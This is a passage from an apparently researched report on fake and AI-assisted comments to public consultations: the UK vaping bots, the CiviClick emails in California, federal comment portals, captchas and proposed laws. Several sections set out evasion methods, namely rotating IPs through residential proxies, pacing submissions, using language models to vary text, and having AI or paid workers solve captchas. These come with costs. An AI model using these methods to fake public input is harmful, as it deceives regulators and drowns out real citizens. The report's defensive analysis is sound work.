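Maani and Gilmore had to take the department's classification on trust. They first requested all the responses under the Freedom of Information Act, but DHSC refused because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request for the flagged responses, saying that exemptions for national security and law enforcement covered the technical and demographic data. When they limited the request to the answers, it released a summary table and a data file. These show that the flagged responses were nearly identical,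 but without the IP addresses and times, nobody outside the department can tell whether it also flagged some real people.

That check may no longer be possible even inside the department. In the privacy notice in the UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), DHSC promised to keep personal information, including IP addresses, for no more than a year after the consultation closed. If DHSC kept that promise, it had deleted the addresses by December 2024, almost two years before the paper came out. Deleting them protects respondents' privacy, but an organiser could still allow the check by having an independent auditor examine the classification before the deletion deadline.

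Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship", but they thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign. They pointed to the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence consultations. In the British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The parallel is loose because those responses may well have been genuine.

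It also does not fit the suspicion well that 64 percent of the respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered the question supported restrictions on disposable vapes. They were a small group (307 people and organisations declared links) and may not reflect what any company wanted. Still, a seller of disposable vapes would have had a more obvious motive, and DHSC did not ask about links to the vaping industry. The bots could also have been sent by a prankster or by somebody hoping to discredit opponents of the ban. The paper recommends more explicit questions about conflicts of interest, which would help with honest companies, but a script can be written to answer "no".

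The *Guardian* blamed AI bots, and Bowthorpe (2026) told doctors the same in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Maani and Gilmore wrote only of bots and automated responses. Somebody may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but a programmer could have written it in minutes without one. The case is good evidence that a consultation without strong checks attracts automation, but it provides very little evidence about what AI adds.

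### What an IP address shows

Each response reaches the web server with an IP address, which the server uses to send its reply. The sender can't simply invent an address, as they can a name, because the reply would go to somebody else's machine and the connection would never open. But the address identifies only the internet connection, not the person using it.

DHSC collected personal information partly to make it harder for individuals to respond more than once, according to its privacy notice. The update log of the UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* shows that the department added IP addresses to the notice only after the consultation had opened. An organiser who plans to rely on IP addresses should tell people so from the first day.

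Getting more IP addresses is not hard. A phone may get a new one when it reconnects to its network. A virtual private network (VPN) passes traffic through a company's servers, so websites receive the company's address instead of the user's. Organisers can block the best-known VPN addresses, but residential proxy services are harder to block because they pass traffic through ordinary household connections.

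If a proxy service charges $5 per gigabyte and each response uses one megabyte, the 17,100 fakes needed to bring opposition to half would cost about $86, or half a cent each. Spread over eight weeks, roughly one would arrive every five minutes. At the same price, an attacker could send 96 fakes to the AI docket that received 95 genuine comments for about 50 cents, using each address only once.

The newer version of the internet's addressing system makes simply counting addresses even less useful. One household commonly gets a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 18 billion billion, and devices often change the one they use to protect their owners' privacy. Unless an organiser counts the whole block as a single source, one laptop can look like a different visitor every time.

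### Varied answers, sent slowly

A more careful attacker would also avoid leaving the other signs found in the vaping case. A program that operates a real browser loads every page in order, so its answers fit the survey flow. It can wait a random time between questions. A language model can fill in the consultation's 27 free-text boxes in a different voice each time.

Researchers who run online surveys have already encountered bots that avoid some of these mistakes. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* surveyed people about a 24-day fire in Tustin, California, and found that bots' written answers made too much sense to tell them apart from people's. The researchers instead looked for sudden influxes of responses, very fast completion, surveys that started or finished at the same moment, and similar email addresses. An operator who sent one response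 every five minutes could avoid the first three signs, and would need only more varied email addresses to avoid the last.

Blank answers, the most striking feature of the vaping bots, are a poor general test for bots. In a health care survey described in *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left 5 percent of questions blank on average, compared with 13 percent for probable humans. A filter built to catch the 2023 bots by their blank answers would have removed a larger share of the humans than of the bots in that survey.

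A more recent dispute shows that IP addresses can settle little. In 2026, two Dutch broadcasters alleged that AI had generated one in three responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco law, and they blamed Philip Morris International (Torbidoni, 2026). DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* put the number of fake "citizen" responses in the hundreds. The company replied that it was "committed to facilitating participation".

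Real vapers who drafted responses with a company's tool and chose to send them would have done so from their own phones and homes. If the company or a contractor sent the responses without the named people's agreement, it could, with care, have made them arrive from similar IP addresses. A cluster of responses from one office would be evidence of unauthorised sending, but the lack of a cluster would not rule it out. Only asking the named people would reliably separate the two cases.

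### People who share an address

Strict limits also exclude real people. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one public address, and offices and universities commonly do the same with their staff and students. Suppose a consultation accepts one response per address, and each address would otherwise send an average of λ genuine responses, scattered at random. The chance that an address sends none is e^(−λ), so a share 1 − e^(−λ) of addresses gets one response accepted. The share of genuine responses refused is therefore

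1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

About 67 million people lived in the UK at the time of the vaping consultation, and 27,025 individuals responded, or roughly one person in 2,500. If 1,000 customers of a mobile network share each address, λ is about 0.4, and the rule refuses 18 percent of the genuine responses sent over that network. If 5,000 share each address, λ is about 2 and the rule refuses 57 percent.

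The real losses could be worse, because people who share an IP address often share an interest. A lecturer who mentions a consultation on AI to a class of sixty may prompt ten responses from one university network in an afternoon, all genuine and some unusually well informed. Engineers at an AI company who disagree with their employer's official response may also send their own from a shared network. An employee who wants to report a safety problem may use a VPN so that nobody can trace the message, and any site that blocks VPNs would refuse it.

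A limit of 20 responses per IP address would let almost everybody in these examples respond. It would also let an attacker send 17,100 fake responses through 855 addresses, or use just 34 addresses to send the 670 that could have decided the question about vape shops. Organisers can choose a limit between one and 20, but none would stop a patient attacker without also blocking real responses from a busy university.

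Japanese authorities blocked submissions by IP address during a consultation on the national energy plan, after a surge in comments linked to AI. Blocking keeps the site from being overloaded and saves officials from reading the blocked comments. But an IP address doesn't show who wrote the text, so the block stops people who use a chatbot to express their own views as well as automated scripts. It also stops colleagues who share the connection, and they may never get a comment on file. DHSC, by contrast, could have restored a real response that it had wrongly flagged, at least while it still held the data.

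For that reason, an organiser facing a flood of responses would do better to limit how quickly an address can submit them than to block it, and to tell anyone who reaches the limit how to respond by another route, such as post or a confirmed email address. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger bot screening and mention address limits and captchas as ways to make bot submissions harder, but note that the incentive to influence consultations would remain. Consultations on AI should have address checks, which take little effort and would stop another attack like the one in 2023. When the checks find a cluster of responses, organisers should read them before deciding that they came from bots.

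## An AI-assisted campaign to Southern California's air regulator, 2025

In 2025, Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to shift homes away from gas heating. They came through CiviClick, which sells software for writing to officials and advertises it as powered by AI. Unlike the bot responses to the British vaping consultation, which gave officials almost no text to examine, these emails had text and named senders. The episode is weak evidence that AI-generated comments can defeat a regulation, although campaigners and legislators have since cited it as proof.

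### Two rules and 20,000 emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which covered gas furnaces and water heaters because they emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 percent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

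Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to organise emails against the rules. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but he hasn't said who paid for the campaign or what it cost. In 2017, the broadband industry paid 49 cents per comment, and its contractors used names they had acquired in bulk. At that rate, 20,000 comments would have cost about $9,800.

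CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, the campaign produced roughly one email for every 25 people approached, which is a good but possible response rate.

The district usually gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item. On 6 June 2025 its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The rules would have passed if two of the seven had voted for them.

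The Los Angeles Times revealed the extent of CiviClick's role in February 2026, in an investigation that also appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in taking credit.

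The board was under plenty of other pressure. The federal prosecutor for the region had warned that he would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* found that a business group's consultant had drafted nearly identical letters for several of these governments.

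The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a statement from politicians who also sat on the district's board, credits the result to more than 250 people who spoke out against the rules. That is not quite accurate, because some of the roughly 250 meeting participants supported the rules. Without a candid account from the board members who voted no, it is impossible to say whether the emails changed any votes.

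### What nobody has established

The headline on the Government Technology version says AI generated the comments, but the article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters. Clevinger later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used those tools in this campaign. Klink defended the campaign as a way to inform constituents and "make it easy for them to voice their concerns". He said the senders were real people who objected to the cost.

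District staff found that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. They also found that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared under different people's names. The misdirected thanks suggests that nobody read that email before it was sent, but a template that fills in the recipient's name could produce the same mistake without AI. The shared address is even weaker evidence, because a platform that sends emails for its users may well send them all from its own address, whether or not the users agreed.

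According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district also examined the emails' language patterns and metadata (technical information such as where a message came from). It found the emails suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written them.

The number of emails is a little uncertain. LAist reported more than 14,500 comments on the rules in total, perhaps because it was writing before the last ones arrived. CiviClick wasn't the only bulk sender. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a searchable database built by groups that supported the rules, attributes most of its entries to CiviClick and another firm, Swing Strategies.

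Other people retold the story with fewer of these doubts. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, refers to more than 20,000 AI-generated comments. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Nichols, a former head of the state's air board, writes of a "flood of fake comments". Associations of cities and counties told the legislature that "many" supposed senders had been unaware of the emails, though the actual number was three.

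CiviClick may be able to settle much of this with its records, since a platform of this kind would normally log who pressed the button, when, and what text was on the screen. In a letter that accompanied the Sierra Club's press release, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. Prosecutors could demand CiviClick's records, which an air district can't easily do. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun.

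### Five replies

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three out of five is 60 percent, but five replies are far too few for the formula used earlier for samples of signatures. It would give 60 percent plus or minus 43 points, so the range would extend past 100 percent. An exact calculation starts from the chance of getting k denials in n replies when a share p of all senders would deny writing:

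n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The 95 percent interval for the share of emails sent without the named person's agreement runs from about 15 to 95 percent, or between about 2,900 and 18,900 of 20,000 emails. At the lower end, the chance of three or more denials in five replies is 2.5 percent, and at the upper end, the chance of three or fewer is also 2.5 percent.

Even this wide range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, which is as doubtful here as it was in the survey of supposed FCC commenters. Suppose people who find a forged email in their name are ten times as likely to reply as people who remember sending one. Then 60 percent of the replies would be denials even if only 13 percent of the emails were forged. If instead most of the forged emails carried dead addresses, so that their supposed senders were only a tenth as likely to reply, 94 percent of the emails would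 have to be forged to produce the same result.

The district could have contacted more people, but that alone would not have helped much. An estimate with a sampling error of five points takes about 384 replies. With only 3 percent of people replying, the district would have had to write to about 13,200 of them, and it would still have known nothing about the other 12,800. If d is the share of everybody contacted who deny sending the email, and r is the share who reply at all, then the true share among the people contacted lies between

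d and d + (1 − r)

Regardless of sample size, the gap between the two ends of the range is 1 − r, where r is the response rate. With a 3 percent response rate, the gap is 97 percentage points.

A smaller survey with persistent follow-up would work much better. Suppose the district picks 500 senders at random, telephones those who don't answer its email, and eventually hears from 400, of whom 240 deny writing. Then between 48 and 68 percent of the 500 emails were unauthorised, depending on the 100 senders who never replied. Sampling error widens the range to about 44 to 72 percent for the whole batch. That is imprecise, but enough to show the board that the emails were a bad guide to public opinion. At 15 minutes of staff time per person, the survey would take 125 hours.

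The district might not need such a high response rate, because clear denials alone set a minimum for the share of emails that were unauthorised. If 65 of 500 randomly chosen people denied sending their emails, the district could be fairly confident that at least 10 percent of the batch was unauthorised, even if nobody else replied. Three denials from 172 people set a minimum of less than half a percent, or roughly 70 emails out of 20,000.

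### Asking about the text

Despite its weaknesses, the district's check addressed the right question, whether the named person had agreed. A captcha can't establish that, because someone working for the campaign could solve it. An IP check would probably have traced the emails to CiviClick's servers whether or not the residents had approved them.

People who deny sending a comment can also be mistaken. The campaign approached people through several channels, and someone who tapped a button on a phone may have forgotten it or never realised that an email would follow. Asking soon after the comment arrives, and showing people the comment, makes such mistakes less likely.

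In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, Antell (2026) describes using an advocacy group's online tool to oppose a merger between two media companies. The tool replaced her statement with an AI-generated letter supporting the merger, which the group's spokesperson conceded "should not have happened". The case shows why officials checking submissions need to consider the text. Antell was a real person who had willingly used the tool, so she would have had to say yes if an official had asked only whether she had taken part in the campaign, but she would have rejected the letter if the official had shown it to her.

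Nastri said in March 2026 that the district was considering a more aggressive check of the existing emails and a secure portal for future comments. Planning Magazine reports that the district might require human verification for every submission. If that means a captcha, it won't address the complaint of the three people who said they knew nothing about the emails. A confirmation email that includes the full comment would do more to address it.

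### Would an AI detector have helped?

People who read a lot of AI-generated text can be very good at spotting it. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five frequent users of ChatGPT judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Most people do much worse. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which readers were right only 50 to 55 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

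Some software detects AI text by finding a watermark, which a model's developer adds by making the model favour certain words in a pattern. This works only if the developer cooperates. Other detectors use statistical patterns in the words, or a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing.

Suvanto and colleagues took statements and motions from the British and Swedish parliaments, 1,400 in each language, all from before ChatGPT. They had a model summarise these texts, had models write new texts from the summaries, and trained a detector to tell the originals from the new versions. When they ran the detector on later documents, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing from 2022 onwards in both parliaments.

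In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 3,068 documents from American and Chinese government sources. Pangram checks each passage and reports what share of the document seems AI-written. It flagged almost nothing in the 864 documents from 2021, so false alarms were rare. By 2026, the average share flagged had risen to 5 percent in the American documents and 7 percent in the Chinese ones. Pangram helped fund the study, but the paper cites independent evaluations from 2025 that rated Pangram the best commercial detector.

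These impressive results come from official documents, which are very different from emails to an air board. Detectors make more mistakes on short texts. Suvanto and colleagues left out Swedish motions of fewer than 2,000 characters, and many emails to a regulator would be shorter than that. General-purpose detectors can also do badly on kinds of writing they were not built for, and people can edit AI text to avoid detection.

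Detectors may also raise false alarms more often for people writing in a second language and for neurodivergent writers, according to research cited by Suvanto and colleagues. In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors are much better, but an agency would still want to test one on letters from the kind of people who write to it. It could use ones it received before ChatGPT came out, since any that the detector flagged would be false alarms.

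The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If 2,000 of 20,000 emails are AI-written, it flags 1,800 of them and 180 human ones, so one in eleven flags is wrong. If only 200 are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 198 human ones, so just over half of the flags are wrong.

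Detectors are better suited to estimating how much AI text there is in a large batch. If a detector flags a share s of the emails, catches a share t of AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the AI-written share is about

(s − f) / (t − f)

If the same detector flagged 30 percent of the emails in a batch, about 33 percent of the batch would be AI-written. The estimate would be much less reliable for a campaign that used a few templates, because a mistake about one template would affect every copy.

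Even a perfect AI detector could not have shown the district whether residents had agreed to the emails sent in their names. If it had found that AI wrote all 20,000 emails, Clevinger's denial would have been false, but every sender might still have read an email and chosen to send it. The three people who knew nothing about their emails would have had the same complaint even if humans had written them all. A detector would be especially misleading in a consultation on AI, because many of the people with the most to say about these systems use them every day.

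### Similar complaints

The allegations about emails to the Bay Area's air regulator are better supported than those about the South Coast. A project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, used the Speak4 platform to send emails opposing air-quality rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not sent the emails in their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent at least 85 of the emails the regulator received. If the ten people's emails were among those 85, at least 12 percent of the 85 were unauthorised, a far higher minimum than anyone has shown for the South Coast.

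The regulator's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Green found that the council received about $150,000 from Chevron, one of its members, during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rules. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for.

In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents and learned that these people had not sent the messages, according to an E&E News report that Takemura cites. The commissioners were not trying to verify the emails, but their replies had the same effect as the South Coast check.

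Washington State's legislature lets people register online as "pro", "con" or "other" before a hearing. In February 2026, more than 100,000 entries opposed a proposed income tax on millionaires, and fewer than 10,000 supported it or chose "other". The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that supporters of the tax had confirmed more than 100 false entries against it, including one in the name of a senator who had co-sponsored the bill. After somebody alerted her, she confirmed the entry on the legislature's list, which shows names, unlike the UK Parliament's petitions site.

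The same group counted more than 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing. Removing that many opposing entries would still leave about 78,000, so duplicates alone can't explain the result. But the form apparently didn't verify anyone's details, and nobody knows how many false entries used a different name each time. In KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026), the clerk of the House said his office was investigating and planned to improve the system.

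*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the Washington campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. But AI could have added little, because people could register a position without writing anything, and an ordinary script can enter names and choose "con".

### California's new law

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against the bill at any stage. The governor signed it on 30 September. Most California bills take effect on the following 1 January (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026).

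The original bill mainly said that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and similar matters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) pointed out that no agency treated AI systems as people, so it wasn't clear what this would change. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, worried that the bill would go too far. They asked how officials would decide that a comment came from an AI without questioning the people who sent it, and the coalition feared that an agency could ignore a real person by declaring them an AI.

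The committee's amendments brought the bill much closer to distinguishing AI-written comments from fake ones. The final law allows people to use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person submitted something. A tenant may therefore have a chatbot draft her comment, but an operator may not have a model write letters under invented names. The law also covers rulemaking by state agencies, so the same distinction would apply if one of them consulted on AI rules.

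Enforcement will be harder. The law lets agencies use certain tools to detect AI, but as the committee described them in June 2026, these tools cover images, audio and video, not text, so they would not have helped with the 20,000 emails. The ban on impersonation also applies only to people who use AI, and its section sets no penalty. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI in the South Coast campaign, the ban would not have covered the emails even if all of them had been forged.

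## The US federal comment portal: its checks, two tests and proposed laws

California's new law doesn't cover comments to federal agencies. Most of these agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The site asks for less than the UK Parliament's petitions form does, since people can comment without giving a name or an email address.

### What the form asks

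A visitor to the portal types a comment or attaches a file, then chooses to file as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously. Individuals and organisations give a name, but the site doesn't check it. The site emails a receipt on request, but the comment reaches the agency whether or not anyone opens the email.

Organisations can file for many people at once by attaching a letter that lists their names, or they can send separate comments through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system pass data directly to another. The Administrative Conference of the United States notes that the API helps agencies handle large volumes of comments from identifiable organisations. But, as in the 2017 net neutrality docket, the agency has to trust that the organisation asked the people it names.

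Some important dockets are not on Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine count more than 200 agencies that use the site for their rules and 129 that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, runs its own system, so a better check on Regulations.gov would not affect comments on an SEC rule about AI in stock trading.

### What a captcha can still do

In November 2024 Regulations.gov was using reCAPTCHA v2, a Google service, according to Richard Revesz, who then headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google's software examines the visitor's browser and connection. It then either accepts the tick or shows a grid of photographs, from which the visitor must pick, for example, the ones that contain traffic lights.

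Software has been able to answer such questions since at least 2024, when Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich adapted an image-recognition model that solved every picture challenge in their tests. By 2025 general-purpose AI models could often do it without special training. Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tested three of them on reCAPTCHA v2 that year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 percent and GPT-5 in 28 percent. Roundtable had a commercial interest in showing that captchas fail, but an academic study, Luo and colleagues' *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), also found that models could solve many of them. Across 20 types of puzzle, the best AI agent solved 40 percent, compared with 93 percent for people.

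Those results may look fairly good for captchas, but a program can try again after a failure. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it needs an average of

1 / s

attempts for each comment. At GPT-5's 28 percent, that is about 3.6 attempts, so 96 fakes would take roughly 343. A site can slow this down by blocking visitors who fail repeatedly, although some of them will be people with poor eyesight. The models in these tests are also more than a year behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, which probably do much better.

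An attacker can get past a captcha by paying people to solve it, since it checks only that a human solved the puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that commercial services charged about a dollar per thousand puzzles. At that price, the puzzles for 96 fake comments would cost about ten cents.

Captchas are still worth having because they stop the simplest scripts and take most visitors only a few seconds. But they add so little to the cost of a fake comment that they would hardly deter anyone with a financial interest in an AI rule.

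### A thousand comments from one student

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a federal agency would accept machine-written comments. Idaho had asked for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government was taking comments on Medicaid's own website. Weiss further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on earlier comments about Medicaid. He then used a program to submit 1,001 comments the model had generated.

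The site accepted them, and they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments so that they wouldn't affect its decision.

He also ran a survey in which people, after training on obvious examples, tried to tell the machine-written comments from the others. They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

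The result was striking in 2019, when most people had never used a language model, but it would not be surprising today. The survey also tested whether people could recognise AI writing, not whether they could identify fake senders. The test did not show that the AI-written comments would have persuaded the officials handling Idaho's request, who never had to weigh them.

### One filing, 999,999 people

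Weiss had to submit 1,001 comments to look like 1,001 people, but in July 2026 Abigail Haddad and Christopher Marcum showed that a single comment on Regulations.gov could look like almost a million.

When somebody attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. Anyone who answered yes could enter a number up to 999,999. The site added that number to the docket's public total without checking it against the file. If filing i claimed to represent kᵢ people, and an ordinary comment counted as one, the total shown was simply

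k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) describes a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket about how the agency plans for land with wilderness characteristics. The docket had received 310 comments on the morning of 16 July. Haddad and Marcum submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999. By the next day the site showed more than a million comments received, with 301 posted.

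They ran the test because of a much more prominent docket. In May the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed what *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes as a comprehensive overhaul of the rules for federal grants. The New York Times and other news outlets had reported that the proposal drew 500,000 comments. The site's counter eventually showed 496,606, but OMB posted only 164,654.

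Haddad and Marcum were right that the counter was unreliable, but their first estimate was too low. In July, when OMB had posted a little over 50,000 comments, they thought the true total was probably close to that. It was about three times as high. Nobody has established who caused the difference of 331,952 between the two final figures. It could have come from either one false claim or an advocacy group that honestly attached a petition with 300,000 signatures.

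GSA has since fixed the form. Marcum and Haddad compared archived copies of the site's code and found that the question disappeared between 12:15 and 3:14 p.m. on 4 September 2026. On 10 September GSA also changed the description of the total, which now refers to comment submissions received, "including unpublished" ones.

It did not correct the old totals. In October, the Bureau of Land Management docket still showed 1,037,743 comments. Subtracting the 999,999 from the test leaves 37,744, compared with 4,477 posted. Marcum and Haddad also randomly sampled 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of them, the numbers received and posted were close. But a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft was listed as having received 656,575 comments, of which the aviation regulator posted four. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that somebody had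 inflated that figure, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

A large gap between comments received and comments posted can have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. After GSA fixed the counter, the portal showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted for the agency's proposal on which waters federal law protects. The posted comments included 47 letters that each represented a mass campaign.

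Inflating the counter did not require a false identity. A real person who commented only once and meant every word could have met all four of the conditions set out at the start, and the total could still have been wrong by almost a million. A more expensive identity check would not have helped much, because the attacker would have paid for it only once.

A reader replying to Haddad and Marcum pointed out a disadvantage of the fix. Organisations that want a high total now have a reason to send each supporter to the site separately, which makes more work for supporters and for the officials who process the comments. The reader had audited attachments that claimed to represent more than 99 comments between 2005 and 2020, and found no inflated numbers from legitimate organisations. He proposed letting organisations file in bulk if they gave a tax number. That would make them easier to hold responsible,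 but many American non-profits' tax numbers are public. GSA could instead publish two figures, one for submissions and one for the people whom filers claim to represent, and label the second as unchecked.

### From recommendations to bills

Federal officials have discussed these problems since well before the counter test. In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted non-binding recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It advised agencies to use software to group identical comments, and suggested that they might post one example from each group. Any total they reported should still include all the copies.

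The Conference also advised agencies that run their own comment sites to consider a captcha. Its recommendation calls reCAPTCHA an "identity proofing tool", although a footnote elsewhere in the document correctly distinguishes captchas from technology that makes commenters prove their identity. The Conference did not recommend that agencies adopt such technology.

The White House statement of November 2024 was mainly a progress report. Revesz wrote that one agency had used grouping software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. His office was working with GSA on more checks when comments are submitted, and had set up an informal group for officials to share advice on problems such as false names. He also acknowledged that AI could help people new to commenting. The work followed from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

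Congress has considered making some of this compulsory. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024, H.R. 7528. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) described it as an attempt to implement the Conference's recommendations. The House passed the bill in 2024, but it never became law. In July 2026 Higgins introduced H.R. 9643, which was almost identical to the version of the earlier bill in the House Oversight Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). The committee then amended the new bill.

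| Matter | Administrative Conference (2021) | H.R. 7528 and H.R. 9643 as introduced | H.R. 9643 after committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | Consider a captcha | Verify as far as possible that a human submitted each comment | Unchanged |
| Mass comments | Group them; optionally post one example; include all copies in totals | Label them; optionally post one example, marked with the number of copies | Label them |
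| Computer-generated comments | Flag them where feasible; disclose any reliance on them | Adopt a policy on them; GAO studies how to identify them | Unchanged |
| Falsely attributed comments | Let the people named ask for removal or anonymity; disclose any reliance on them | No provision | No provision |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), an agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted each electronic comment. This requirement concerns who submits a comment, not who writes it. A person who submits a chatbot's draft herself would pass, and so would a contractor's employee who pastes in comments under names from a marketing list. But a blind man who asks an AI agent to fill in the form might fail, even if he dictated every word.

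An agency might satisfy this clause by keeping its captcha, or it might read "greatest extent possible" as a reason to demand much more. OMB would have 240 days to issue guidance, which would probably settle the matter. The bill does not specify what an agency should do with a comment that fails the check.

The labelling clause applies to organised submissions of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people. Agencies would have to mark the public copies as part of a mass submission. Identical letters from union members would be labelled, but an operator who had a model write five thousand different letters might avoid the label, unless the agency treated letters with the same arguments as substantively identical. Both versions of the bill state that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, but a reader may still take the label as a reason to ignore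 a comment from a real union member.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) dropped the clause that would have let agencies post a single example of a mass comment, along with the duty to mark that example with the number of copies. People could more easily check that their own comment had arrived if agencies posted every copy. But some agencies already post single examples, and the amended bill would not require them to state the number of copies.

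The bill defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance is produced primarily by software "rather than by a human being". It's unclear whether that covers the tenant, who supplied the complaint but not the sentences. The bill would leave each agency to set its own policy on posting and considering such comments within one year. GAO would have two years to recommend ways of identifying them, so the agencies' policies would be due a year before its advice.

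The largest omission in Higgins's bill concerns falsely attributed comments. He told the House Oversight Committee that many repetitive comments had come from "false profiles", according to its *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Yet neither version of the bill requires agencies to check whether the named person agreed to a comment, or to remove it when that person complains.

The bill would also leave out many consultations on AI, because it defines a comment as a submission under section 553(c), which covers only proposed rules. It wouldn't cover the AI Action Plan request or the FTC's draft policy statement. Agencies might apply the same checks to everything on Regulations.gov for convenience, but the bill wouldn't require it.

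The committee approved the bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Higgins said he had changed it to address the minority's concerns, but Legis1, which tracks Congress, lists only Democrats among those voting no. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records no action after the vote. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

In October 2026 the Administrative Conference asked for views on how agencies collect, share and answer comments on proposed rules, with responses due by 28 December, according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The request could lead to new recommendations, though these would be no more binding than those of 2021.

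### Should commenters have to identify themselves?

None of these proposals would end anonymous comments, but Blake Oliver argues in *The IRS Can’t Tell Who’s Real Anymore* that agencies need a way to verify that each comment came from an identifiable person or organisation, possibly by requiring commenters to authenticate themselves.

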